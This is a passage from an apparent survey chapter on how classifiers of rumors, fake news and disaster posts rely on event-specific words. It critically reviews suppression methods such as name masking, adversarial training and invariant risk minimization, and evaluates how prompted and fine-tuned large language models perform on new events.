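If event words cause classifiers to fail on new events, training that suppresses those words should improve the results. Researchers have tried several such methods since 2018. Each attempt also tests whether event words cause the failures, although many of the methods change other things at the same time.

In the earlier example with two events and one genuine cue, removing the event names from the training data would leave accuracy on a new event at 75 percent, because the new posts do not contain those names. Suppression still prevents errors when one of those names appears in a different kind of story, and it can lead a classifier to learn genuine cues that it would otherwise neglect.

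### Hiding names

The simplest method replaces each name with a marker for its kind, so that "The bridge in Kaikoura has collapsed" becomes "The bridge in LOCATION has collapsed". *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning* tests this on posts from TREC-IS. The researchers used an automatic tool to replace names, dates and numbers with markers, and they also replaced hashtags and web addresses. Before fine-tuning BERT on the labels, they trained it to predict hidden words in the disaster posts, hiding the markers more often than ordinary words so that it would learn how people write about disasters in general. For comparison, they trained another copy of BERT to predict hidden words in posts with the names left in.

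The table gives macro F1 for 25 types of information. The familiar posts are a random tenth of the training data, and the new posts come from later events.

| Training | Familiar events | New events |
|---|---|---|
| No extra practice | 0.531 | 0.269 |
| Practice with names left in | 0.551 | 0.245 |
| Practice with names replaced | 0.481 | 0.307 |

Replacing the names lowered the score on familiar events and raised it on new ones. A general improvement in training would have raised both scores, so this is good evidence that BERT had relied on names and that this reliance lowered its score on new events. Of the three versions, the one that scored highest on familiar events scored lowest on new ones, so a developer who compared them only on familiar events would choose that version.

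Hiding names recovered only about 15 percent of the score that BERT lost between familiar and new events (0.038 of 0.262). Without the extra training, replacing the names raised the score on new events only to 0.276. The benefit was larger for six rare but urgent types of information, such as search and rescue, where the score rose from 0.236 to 0.306.

Hiding names does not hide every event keyword. The tool had an F1 of only 0.69 on a sample of 300 tweets, so it missed or misidentified many names. Other keywords are ordinary words. *Evolving to the Future* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46 of the 48 Twitter15 posts about one event contain both "white house" and "rainbow". A tool that hid "White House" would probably leave "rainbow", which could identify the event just as well.

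### A separate model for the names

Zhu and colleagues left the names in the posts and trained a second model that saw nothing else. During training, they combined its output with that of an ordinary fake-news detector:

p = σ( α·r_P + (1 − α)·r_E )

Here r_P is the detector's log-odds that a post is fake, based on the whole post, r_E is the log-odds based on the names alone, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The number α sets the balance between the two models. Training minimizes the error of p plus 0.2 times the error of the name model on its own. For new posts, Zhu and colleagues discard the name model and use σ(r_P). They expect the name model to account for the effect of the names during training, so that the detector learns less of it.

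In the two-event example, this works only partly. The best combined log-odds are ± 2.2 for the event name and ± 1.1 for the genuine cue, and the name model does best on its own with ± 2.2. If training reaches both optima, the detector's output is

r_P = ± 2.2 ± 1.1/α

The detector therefore keeps the full weight on the event name, but its weight on the genuine cue grows. The two weights are equal when α is 0.5, and the genuine cue decides the label only when α is below 0.5. Adding the two log-odds without α would leave the detector using only the genuine cue. Real training may stop well short of these optima, so the formula is only a guide to what a neural network would learn.

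Zhu and colleagues trained five detectors on news from before 2018 and tested them on news from 2018. Adding the name model raised macro F1 by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo posts and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop articles. BERT's score rose from 0.760 to 0.771 on Weibo and from 0.787 to 0.797 on GossipCop. They also deleted or masked random words and names during training, which may account for part of the gain.

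Even a perfect remedy might not raise accuracy much more on such data. Donald Trump's name, whose link to the label reversed in 2018, appears in 144 of that year's 6,128 Weibo posts. A detector that labeled all 144 real would be wrong about 96, and correcting those errors would improve accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

Seeberger and colleagues adapted the method to disasters. Their second model, called a bias model, received only names, hashtags and numbers, and contributed a tenth of the combined prediction during training. They also masked half of these event words at random and gave the classifier a separate attention component for each type of disaster. They trained on earlier disasters and tested on later ones. The table shows macro F1 in percent. It also includes a version of adversarial training, which the next part explains.

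| Method | HumAID | CrisisLex | TREC-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.6 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial training | 69.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Masking alone | 69.1 | 54.4 | 52.7 |
| Full method without the bias model | 70.2 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
| Full method | 70.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Masking alone achieved more than half of the full method's gain on CrisisLex and TREC-IS, and about a quarter of it on HumAID. Without the bias model, the method kept 61 to 90 percent of its gain, possibly because the bias model contributes only a small share of the prediction. In the two-event example, when the event name and the genuine cue disagree, a main model trained alongside the bias model would still predict the label suggested by the name, with 73 percent confidence instead of 75.

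Seeberger and colleagues also tried a stronger method called product of experts, which trains the bias model first and then trains the main model mostly on what the bias model gets wrong. Macro F1 on HumAID fell from 68.6 to 26.0. They suspect that the bias model had captured more than bias, which kept the main model from learning essential features. For example, a number in a disaster post may be a casualty count, which is a genuine cue for some labels.

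Zhang and colleagues removed the event's influence after training instead. They trained a main classifier and an event-only classifier separately, then subtracted a multiple of the second output from the first:

final output = main output − β × event-only output

During training, the event-only classifier received the average representation of all posts about an event, so it could not tell those posts apart. In the two-event example, subtracting with β = 1 removes the event name's ±2.2 exactly. But posts about a new event contain neither name, so there is nothing to subtract and accuracy stays at 75 percent. Subtraction can help on a new event only if the event-only classifier responds to that event, for instance because it resembles an old one.

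Zhang and colleagues' system nevertheless did far better than others on new events. It was 71.8 percent accurate on Twitter15 and 77.7 percent on Twitter16, compared with 36.0 and 41.9 percent for BERT. The subtraction is unlikely to explain most of this advantage, because the main classifier also used the network of replies and trained on slightly altered copies of each post's representation. Reply networks can also carry the source cues that helped a simple random forest on these two datasets. They did not report results without the subtraction.

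On PHEME, which lacks those cues, the system separated rumors from non-rumors with about 60 percent accuracy. Non-rumors make up 63 percent of the posts in the version used, so always answering "not a rumor" would be slightly more accurate if the test events had the same proportions.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to remove event information from a classifier's internal representation. *EANN* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for detecting fake news about new events. In this system, a feature extractor turns each post and its image into a vector. A detector uses the vector to predict whether the post is fake, and an event discriminator uses the same one to predict which event the post is about.

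The detector and the discriminator each learn to predict as well as they can. The feature extractor learns to help the detector and hinder the discriminator. Its parameters θ change by this rule at each step:

θ ← θ − η ( ∂L_label/∂θ − λ·∂L_event/∂θ )

L_label is the detector's error, L_event is the discriminator's error, and η is the step size. The minus sign before λ is the gradient reversal, which makes each step change θ to reduce the detector's error and increase the discriminator's error. Ordinary training would reduce both. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives the two goals equal weight.

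Suppose that strengthening the signal from the name "Corrow" reduces the label error at a rate of 0.8 and the event error at a rate of 0.5. The net push toward using the name is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If a missing source, a genuine cue, reduces the label error at a rate of 0.4 and does not reduce the event error, its net push is 0.4. The signal from the missing source therefore grows faster than the signal from the name, although the name predicts the label better in the training data.

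When events and labels are closely linked, no representation can predict the training labels perfectly and also hide all information about the event. In Twitter15, for example, knowing that a post is labeled "true" rules out the events with other labels.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested gradient reversal on the task of finding critical tweets about disasters. For each type of disaster, they trained on all events but one and tested on the remaining event. They represented words with either GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, or BERT. The table gives the average F1 for critical tweets.

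| Test events | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, adversarial | BERT, ordinary | BERT, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.378 | 0.403 | 0.321 | 0.342 |
| Floods | 0.335 | 0.420 | 0.346 | 0.416 |
| Typhoons | 0.246 | 0.286 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| Attacks | 0.305 | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.247 |
| Floods and typhoons together | 0.315 | 0.289 | 0.358 | 0.358 |

The gain was largest for floods, at 0.07 to 0.09. As a control, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained another model to predict the event without reversing the gradient. On floods it scored 0.358 with GloVe and 0.333 with BERT, so the extra event labels alone did not produce the gain. The researchers had removed hashtags, links and user mentions before training any of the models, so the reversal must have acted on other words.

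The way Spiliopoulou and colleagues selected models may inflate these scores. They kept the version of each model from the training round with the highest F1 for critical tweets, and they do not mention a separate validation set. If they chose the round using the test event, a method whose scores fluctuate more from round to round would benefit more.

Adversarial training did not reliably help on attacks, a group that includes shootings, bombings and explosions. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suspected that mixing event types was the problem and tested this by combining floods with typhoons. The method had helped on each type separately, but on the combined data it made no difference with BERT and lowered the score with GloVe.

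The discriminator may explain this failure. When the training data include both floods and typhoons, it can use words such as "river" and "wind" to narrow down which event a text is about. Gradient reversal then pushes the feature extractor to discard words that describe the danger, along with the place names. Seeberger and colleagues' small gains from adversarial training fit this account, because their datasets also mix disaster types.

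### Separating event from truth

Pu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DEAR*, kept the event information but tried to confine it to a separate representation. Their system splits the vector for each article into two, c for signs of whether it is fake and e for signs of the event. In the first phase of training, it mixes c with the event vector e′ of another, randomly chosen article:

c̃ = α·c + (1 − α)·AdaIN(e′, c)

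AdaIN adjusts e′ to match the average and spread of c's values, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The detector must predict the first article's label from c̃, which should teach it to ignore event information. The system mixes e with signs of truth from another article in the same way. In the second phase, Pu and colleagues hold the two classifiers fixed and adjust the representations so that c contains no information about the event and e contains none about the label. The system uses only c on new articles.

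They tested the system on four PHEME events, each time training on the other three. They also tested transfer between datasets about COVID-19, celebrity gossip and politics. The table compares their reported accuracy, in percent, with the share of the most common class in each test set, calculated from the counts they give.

| Test data | Most common class | EANN | RoBERTa | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
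| Ferguson unrest | 75.15 | 75.15 | 76.29 | 79.27 |
| Sydney siege | 57.25 | 75.43 | 76.49 | 81.46 |
| Charlie Hebdo shooting | 77.97 | 78.64 | 83.16 | 84.82 |
| Ottawa shooting | 52.81 | 70.11 | 77.53 | 80.62 |
| COVID-19 | 78.29 | 63.45 | 64.90 | 66.34 |
| GossipCop | 50.27 | 50.64 | 52.69 | 63.43 |
| PolitiFact | 55.70 | 62.15 | 60.82 | 70.04 |

On Ferguson, a program that labeled all 1,143 posts "real" would be right on 859 of them, for an accuracy of 75.15 percent, and its F1 for real posts would be 85.81 percent. EANN's scores match both figures to two decimal places, so it almost certainly gave every post the same label. Its macro F1 would then be only 43 percent.

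On Ferguson, DEAR does better than that by only about 4 points. The Sydney and Ottawa results are much stronger evidence that it learned something useful, because their classes are nearly balanced. On COVID-19, DEAR and every other method in the comparison do worse than always answering "real".

Its gains over RoBERTa range from 1.4 to 10.7 points. Some of them may come from its more elaborate text encoder, which Pu and colleagues found to help on its own. They also chose two of the settings by comparing accuracy on the Ferguson and GossipCop tests, so those two results, including the GossipCop gain that is the largest in the table, are probably somewhat too high.

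In the PHEME tests, "fake" means any rumor, as in the study by Ni and colleagues, so DEAR learned to separate rumors from other posts. This is the easier of the two PHEME tasks on new events. Only 393 of the 1,972 rumors in the five-event release proved false, according to *ISBC* (2026), a study of text representations.

### Penalizing links that vary

Invariant risk minimization does not require a list of event words. It divides the training data into environments, such as different sources or periods, and looks for cues that predict the label equally well in all of them. The practical version that Grunenwald and colleagues tested minimizes

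Σₑ [ Rₑ + λ·(dRₑ/dw at w = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the classifier's average error in environment e when its log-odds are multiplied by a number w. If changing w slightly from 1 would reduce this error, the classifier is overconfident or underconfident in that environment, and training adds a penalty.

For a classifier that uses one cue with weight a, where the cue is right in a share q of the posts, the derivative is

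dR/dw = a·(σ(a) − q)

A genuine cue that is right 75 percent of the time in every environment has a best weight of 1.1, which makes the penalty zero in all of them. For a spurious cue that is right 70 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in another, the best weight is 0.85 in the first and 2.2 in the second. Only a weight of zero removes the penalty in both, so a large λ leads the classifier to drop the cue.

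Grunenwald and colleagues added shortcuts of varying strength to two training environments, then reversed them in the test data. The table gives accuracy for shortcuts that arose from a common cause, the mechanism closest to the one in event data.

| Task | Same kind of data: ordinary | Same kind of data: invariant | Shortcut reversed: ordinary | Shortcut reversed: invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
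| Helpfulness of book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| News topics | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Film genres | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

Across all three mechanisms and three tasks, the method raised accuracy on reversed shortcuts by 7 to 58 points and lowered accuracy on data like the training set by 2 to 12 points. It also worked on the link between professions and gender, which occurs in real text. Average accuracy with that link reversed rose from 43.4 to 78.8 percent.

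Real names were harder to suppress without lowering accuracy on other reviews. In the movie reviews with actors' names, a strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4 to 67.1 percent when the name contradicted the label, but lowered it from 75.9 to 71.6 percent on unaltered reviews. A weaker penalty raised average accuracy across all the test conditions from 73.9 to 74.5 percent, but reduced reliance on the names much less.

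These are the largest gains from any suppression method discussed here, but the tests differ from classifying a new event. Each shortcut appeared in both training environments, where its link to the label differed in strength, and the link was then reversed in the test data. Most event keywords appear in only one event, so their link to the label cannot vary between events.

If each event in the two-event example is its own environment, invariant risk minimization would return the same classifier as ordinary training, whatever the value of λ. The name of event A has a weight of 2.2, which is exactly right for A, and it never appears in B. The same holds for B's name. The ordinary classifier's log-odds are therefore correctly scaled in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

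Event-level labeling does not help either. The name then always predicts the correct label within its own event, so q is 1 and the derivative is a·(σ(a) − 1). This approaches zero as the weight grows, so the classifier can avoid the penalty by relying even more on the name.

The method suits names that stay in the news. If one environment contained Weibo posts from before 2018 and the other posts from 2018, Trump's name would be linked to real news in the first and to fake news in the second, and the penalty would apply. The method might also reduce reliance on some names that appear in only one event. A language model represents similar names with similar vectors, so a weight learned for one town could cause errors in posts about another. Grunenwald and colleagues did not test this, and they kept the language model fixed, so their results may not apply to full fine-tuning.

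### Balancing groups of posts

Another remedy is to balance the training examples. Ravuru and Srivastava grouped the training texts by label and by whether they contained a cue that UNMASK had confirmed. They sampled the same number of texts from each group, so the cue no longer predicted the label within the sample, and retrained only the classifier's last layer on those texts.

Balancing improved accuracy where UNMASK had found shortcuts. Accuracy rose by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat simple rules such as counting shared words. On toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group reached 70.1 percent, matching a version that used human labels for the groups. Balancing did not help on movie reviews, where UNMASK had found no cue that the classifier used. This suggests that the gains elsewhere came from removing the shortcuts, not simply from retraining.

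Balancing for event keywords can discard most of the data. In the two-event example with 1,000 posts, event A has 450 rumors and 50 non-rumors, and event B has the reverse. Taking 50 posts from each group removes the link between event and label but leaves 200 posts. In the HumAID data for the Kaikoura and Mexico earthquakes, the smallest group for the label "caution and advice" has 35 posts, so a balanced sample would contain 140 of the 4,253 posts. Giving more weight to posts from small groups would avoid discarding the others, but the classifier could memorize those few posts, as Sagawa and colleagues found in large image models.

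Balancing labels within each event is impossible when all posts about an event share one label. For example, Twitter15 has no posts about Paul Walker's death labeled "false", so that group contains nothing to reweight. With 298 events and four labels, there are 1,192 possible groups, and at least 894 of them are empty if every event has a single label. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the number of events makes both reweighting and adversarial training unsuitable for fake-news detection.

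### Rewriting the posts

Wan and colleagues used a large language model to rewrite every text before training and testing. One version paraphrased the text, another summarized its factual content, and a third neutralized a feature such as sentiment. They tested these versions on the datasets in which they had linked writing styles to labels and then reversed the link.

Rewriting the texts removed much of the shortcuts' effect. Paraphrasing raised BERT's average accuracy from 7.0 to 63.4 percent when word choice was the shortcut, and summarizing raised it from 9.1 to 40.0 percent when sentiment was the shortcut. Both results were below BERT's 78.1 percent accuracy on the original texts. When the texts contained almost no planted cue, rewriting lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, perhaps because it altered some of the claims.

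These results provide little information about event keywords. A faithful paraphrase or good summary of "The Corrow Dam has burst" still names the dam. Rewriting could make identical headlines differ, but it is designed to preserve the facts that identify the story. Wan and colleagues did not report whether rewriting helps when the link between topic and label reverses.

### Adding the publisher's history

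Wu and Hooi took a different approach and gave the classifier more evidence. Their method, publisher style aggregation, collects the posts in the dataset by the same account and averages or adds their word vectors. A neural network turns the result into a vector s that represents the publisher's style, and the classifier adds this to the vector h for the post itself:

prediction = softmax( W₂ᵀ(h + W₁ᵀs) )

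Here W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The idea comes from human fact-checkers, who may read an account's earlier posts to judge how much to trust it.

The method's accuracy on new events was 61.8 percent on Twitter15, compared with 42.8 percent for the best established model, and 64.9 percent on Twitter16, compared with 44.3 percent. When trained on Twitter15 and tested on Twitter16, it was 64.0 percent accurate, compared with 46.6 percent for the same classifier without publisher information. On PHEME it was 46.3 percent accurate, only 3 points above the best established model.

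The publisher may be a new shortcut. Wu and Hooi found that most publishers in Twitter15 posted under a single label, which is why the method works. Their splits separate events but not publishers, so the same account can appear in the training and test data. A classifier could associate an account's style with its usual label, as other classifiers do with familiar events.

Source cues make this more likely, because a publisher's style may reveal which earlier collection a post came from. When Zhang and colleagues retested the method, one version had an F1 of 0.92 for unverified rumors in Twitter15 but only 0.36 for true ones. Such uneven results would be surprising if that version had learned a general way to judge credibility.

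A publisher's record can still be useful evidence when the news changes, because an account that has often spread false stories deserves more suspicion. But a new account has no record, and a good record misleads when a usually reliable account makes a mistake. Testing on publishers absent from the training data, as Verhoeven and colleagues did with their news classifier, would show how much of the gain depends on recognizing particular publishers.

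### Why the gains are small

The next table compares several gains with the original drop. The last column gives the share of the gap between familiar and new events that each method recovered. For the rumor datasets, the starting point is the best of the established models that Wu and Hooi tested.

| Method | Dataset | Familiar events | New events, before | New events, after | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
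| Hiding names | TREC-IS | 0.531 | 0.269 | 0.307 | 15% |
| Publisher history | PHEME | 69.2% | 43.4% | 46.3% | 11% |
| Publisher history | Twitter15 | 89.2% | 42.8% | 61.8% | 41% |
| Publisher history | Twitter16 | 90.2% | 44.3% | 64.9% | 45% |
| Zhang and colleagues' system | Twitter15 | 89.2% | 42.8% | 71.8% | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues' system | Twitter16 | 90.2% | 44.3% | 77.7% | 73% |

All the large recoveries were on the two datasets with source cues, by systems that use information beyond the post. Hiding names, the one method in the table that only suppresses event information, recovered much less.

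Event words may still have been important, because they raise the score on familiar events in a way they cannot on a new event. In the two-event example, suppressing the names would lower accuracy on the familiar events to 75 percent and leave accuracy on new events unchanged, so the gap would disappear. The TREC-IS experiment partly followed this pattern, with more than half of the reduction in its gap coming from the lower score on familiar events.

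Suppression is also imprecise. Masking leaves in words such as "rainbow". Product of experts and adversarial training on mixed disasters seem to have removed useful evidence along with the shortcuts. A method that removes some shortcuts and some genuine cues may show no net gain, because the two effects can offset each other even if both are large.

Even if training suppressed event information perfectly, other causes of the drop in performance on new events would remain, such as differences in language and label definitions, or posts that contain too little evidence.

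It would be fairer to compare a classifier's score on a new event with the best score that genuine cues allow than with its score on familiar events. For disaster and abuse posts, researchers could estimate that best score by asking people who know nothing about an event to label posts with the event words hidden. If a classifier scored close to those people on a new event, further remedies for shortcuts would improve its score little, however far it had originally dropped from the score on familiar events.

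## Large language models as classifiers of new events

Other classifiers acquire event shortcuts when they are trained on a dataset. Prompting a language model does not change its parameters, so the model cannot learn from a dataset that posts about "Corrow" are usually false, or learn from it to neglect a genuine cue.

A prompted language model brings knowledge from its earlier training, which may include news about the test events, and even the test labels themselves. A prompt also gives the model less information about how people applied the labels than thousands of labeled posts would, so the model could avoid a dataset's shortcuts and still classify its posts badly.

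### Results from 2026

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. One of them, GPT-5.2, was trained on data ending in August 2025, so it could not have learned how these events turned out. A language model wrote the claims from news reports, and the researchers checked them. The claims are real, fake or ambiguous in nearly equal numbers, so chance accuracy is about 33 percent.

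Each model received a claim, short background notes and details of news pages, such as their headlines. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models, broken down by the latest pages they received.

| Model | Three days before the event | Day of the event | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3% | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
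| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 72.3% | 74.0% |

When given news from the days around an event, the best language models labeled about four claims in five correctly. No rumor detector in the earlier tests came close to that accuracy when judging the truth of posts about new events from their text alone. But the language models had news reports to check the claims against, and Xu and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on older events for comparison.

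The first column suggests that the claims also contain artificial cues. The researchers judged that the earliest pages were enough to settle only 694 of the claims. This evidence allows at most about 49 percent accuracy, which a model would reach by labeling those claims correctly and calling the rest ambiguous, but gpt-oss-120b reached 55.8 percent. It may have relied on how the language model worded its fake claims, or on information in the background notes, which the same language model wrote after seeing all the evidence.

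Prompted models do much worse at deciding whether a post is a rumor. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* reports results with basic prompts on five PHEME events. DeepSeek-V3 recognized only 16 to 42 percent of the rumors in each event, but 78 to 92 percent of the non-rumors. Qwen-Plus recognized 87 to 94 percent of the rumors, but only 19 to 35 percent of the non-rumors.

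If these rates apply to every post in the five events, macro F1 is about 0.54 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.47 for Qwen-Plus. BERT scored 0.71 on PHEME events absent from its training data. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus seem to use different definitions of a rumor, and a few words of instruction may not be enough to resolve the difference.

Training on text about the events may even have hurt DeepSeek-V3's performance. Most of PHEME's rumors did not turn out to be false, and a model trained on later reports that a story was true may classify it as a non-rumor.

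The evidence for prompted models is stronger on disaster posts. In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, GPT-4o had an average macro F1 of 0.641 on ten HumAID disasters without any labeled examples. BERTweet, a relative of BERT trained on tweets, scored 0.678 after training on all the labeled training posts from the same disaster, 0.606 with 50 labeled posts per category, and 0.423 with five. GPT-4o would therefore be a strong option in the first hours of a disaster, before anyone has labeled posts. In the same paper, the newer GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o.

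The study does not include a classifier trained on earlier disasters, which is the alternative an agency would have in practice. HumAID has been public since 2021, so its posts and labels may be in GPT-4o's training data.

GPT-4o's F1 varied greatly between categories: 0.885 for reports of injured or dead people, 0.526 for urgent requests and 0.276 for "other relevant information". *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven models small enough to run on a laptop. The best of them, Qwen3 8B, had an F1 of 0.894 for injured or dead people and 0.394 for urgent requests. Gemma 2 identified 82 percent of the urgent requests, but only 9 percent of the posts it labeled as urgent requests actually were.

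Molek and colleagues' prompts contained the instructions given to HumAID's human labelers, so missing definitions do not explain the low scores. The labelers may have followed habits that the instructions don't describe. A trained classifier can learn those habits from the labels, which gives it an advantage unrelated to event words.

Newer models did not do better on cancer misinformation either. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports F1 scores, weighted by class size, of 0.885 for GPT-5.5 and 0.888 for both GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash when the prompt included no examples. These scores are high, but many claims about cancer can be checked against settled medical knowledge, unlike claims about breaking news.

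### Comparisons with trained classifiers

Two studies from 2025 compared trained classifiers with small prompted models that are now old. Seeberger and colleagues gave the prompted models each dataset's labeling guidelines and one example of every information type. All the test disasters were new to the trained classifiers. The table gives macro F1 in percent.

| Model | HumAID | CrisisLex | TREC-IS |
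|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 68.6 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| Seeberger and colleagues' classifier | 70.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompted | 31.7 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 51.8 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 54.2 | 41.7 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompted | 57.8 | 45.3 | 26.6 |

Even ordinary BERT, despite any shortcuts it had learned, beat the best prompted model by 7 to 24 points. The gap was widest on TREC-IS, where a post can have several labels. A classifier that relies partly on event words can still learn more about the task than a model given only the guidelines.

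Scores rose with model size. GPT-4o later scored 0.641 on HumAID, which fits the trend, although the result comes from a different selection of disasters. Larger models are also slower. Qwen2.5 14B took 256 to 409 times as long per post as the trained classifier on the same hardware. Classifying 6,463 posts with GPT-4o cost $17.83, or about 0.28 cents each. At that price, the 24 million posts gathered for HumAID would cost about $66,000 to classify.

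Wan and colleagues included two prompted models, Mistral and Llama 3, in their tests of planted writing styles. On the original texts, Mistral was 53.9 percent accurate and Llama 3 58.8 percent, compared with roughly 80 percent for the trained detectors. On the rewritten texts, where reversed style cues had misled those detectors, Mistral's accuracy stayed between 51.9 and 54.5 percent, and Llama 3's accuracy fell by at most about 6 points.

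The prompted models' stability is weak evidence of robustness. They were not trained on the altered texts, so they could not learn the planted link, and the test could measure only how rewriting affected them. Their accuracy also started close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

Jin and colleagues compared RoBERTa with a prompted model for abuse detection in 2023. RoBERTa led by 0.19 in macro F1 on a random split, but the prompted model did better on the later Waseem tweets. Much of RoBERTa's lead therefore came from patterns that did not last, and without them the prompted model's general knowledge was more useful.

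### Knowledge of past events

A large language model's training data from 2024 probably includes reports that Paul Walker died in 2013. If the model labels a post about his death "true", it may be relying on those reports rather than on evidence in the post. Unlike a classifier that has only linked his name with a label, it might correctly reject a false story about the actor. But its training data contains no reports of events that happened after the data was collected, so its score on Twitter15 would overstate its performance on new rumors.

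Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured this effect in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*. They asked models to label 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with many claims from 2020, as true or false without any evidence. They then replaced names, places and dates with markers and asked again. The table gives the share of true claims that each model recognized as true.

| Model | Names shown | Names hidden |
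|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 13% |
| phi-4 | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 39% | 69% |

When names were hidden, Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 67.8 percent, because the model also began to reject more of the false claims. About 68 percent of the claims are false, so the model did no better than a program that always answers "false".

Hiding a name also makes a claim harder to check, even if a model has not memorized the outcome. Lu and Setiawan therefore included GPT-2 XL, whose training text ends in 2017 and predates 97.5 percent of the claims. It did not start rejecting true claims when the names were hidden, and they conclude that most of the drop in Qwen3-14B comes from memorized outcomes.

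GPT-2 XL is a poor control, however, because it may have had little ability to judge claims even with the names visible. It is a much older and weaker model, and its accuracy of 60.6 percent was below that of always answering "false". Comparing true and false claims within one model gives better evidence. Hiding names lowered the probability that Qwen3-14B gave to "true" by 28 points for true claims but only 9 points for false ones. A general drift toward "false" would have lowered both about equally.

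The names therefore helped Qwen3-14B recall relevant knowledge, but not necessarily the outcome. For the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, the model could have recalled news of the campaign itself or earlier news of West's political ambitions, which a fact-checker in 2020 could also have used.

A language model can mislabel a claim even if its training data covered that claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-level scale. Without outside evidence, standard models had a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, although many of the fact-checks were years old and available online. *DCR* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5's training data included material related to LIAR2, another six-level dataset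 of political claims. Even models that the researchers deliberately trained on the test data reached only about 45 to 50 percent accuracy.

### Labeled examples in the prompt

Developers often add a few labeled posts to a prompt to show how the labels work. Suppose a prompt contains two posts about the Corrow dam, both labeled "false", and two about Ada Quill, both labeled "true". Within the prompt, each name predicts the label perfectly. If the next post reports that Corrow has opened a bridge, the model could answer "false" because of the name, even though its parameters have not changed.

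When a prompt contains only a few labeled examples, a link between a name and a label can easily arise by chance. If a name appears in two example posts whose labels are independent and equally likely to be true or false, the two labels will match in half of all prompts. Choosing examples that resemble the new post could make the problem worse, because the most similar posts are often about the same event.

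Examples seem to change overall scores only a little. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, one example raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.888 to 0.891, and five examples raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 0.888 to 0.893. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) gave models seven examples to help them classify the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising. The best model improved slightly, and several smaller ones hardly changed.

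These averages cannot show whether a model follows event names in its examples, because a better understanding of the labels could offset errors caused by the names. *Large Language Models Can Be Lazy Learners* (Tang et al., 2023), cited in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), analyzes shortcuts from prompt examples in general. A researcher could test for event shortcuts by swapping only the event names between the example posts, leaving the labels in place, and checking whether predictions change for new posts with those names. If the model had learned only what the labels mean, its predictions should stay nearly the same.

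### Fine-tuning a large model

Fine-tuning a large language model on event data brings back the problem of shortcut learning, because training again rewards any pattern that predicts the labels. A large model can learn to use names as cues as readily as GPT-2 did with the planted actors' names.

In an extreme case, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on the LiveFact test claims and their correct labels, mixed with general instructions. Its accuracy on those claims rose from 77.0 to 99.9 percent, then fell to 84.8 percent when they replaced the main names in the claims and evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump".

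The relationship between each claim and its evidence stayed the same, so the loss of 15 points shows that many of the fine-tuned model's answers depended on names. The model still performed better than before fine-tuning, perhaps because it recognized the rest of the wording or had learned the task better. An index combining lost accuracy and changed answers was 0.08 for the original model and 5.18 for the fine-tuned one, so the original model depended very little on the particular names.

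This experiment measures memorization of the test itself, not how a large model fine-tuned on old events performs on new ones. In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HumAID and reached 79.6 percent accuracy, which they describe as a 37.79 percent gain over prompting. If the test posts cover the same disasters as the training posts, event words could account for part of that gain. Adding similar labeled posts to the fine-tuned model's prompt lowered its accuracy, which Han and colleagues attribute to errors in those posts' labels.

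### Testing on events after the training cutoff

A fair test would use events that happened after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. This date is sometimes hard to determine. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation-checking programs, had to infer it for some models from their release dates. It also found that what a model has seen in training can differ from what it reliably recalls.

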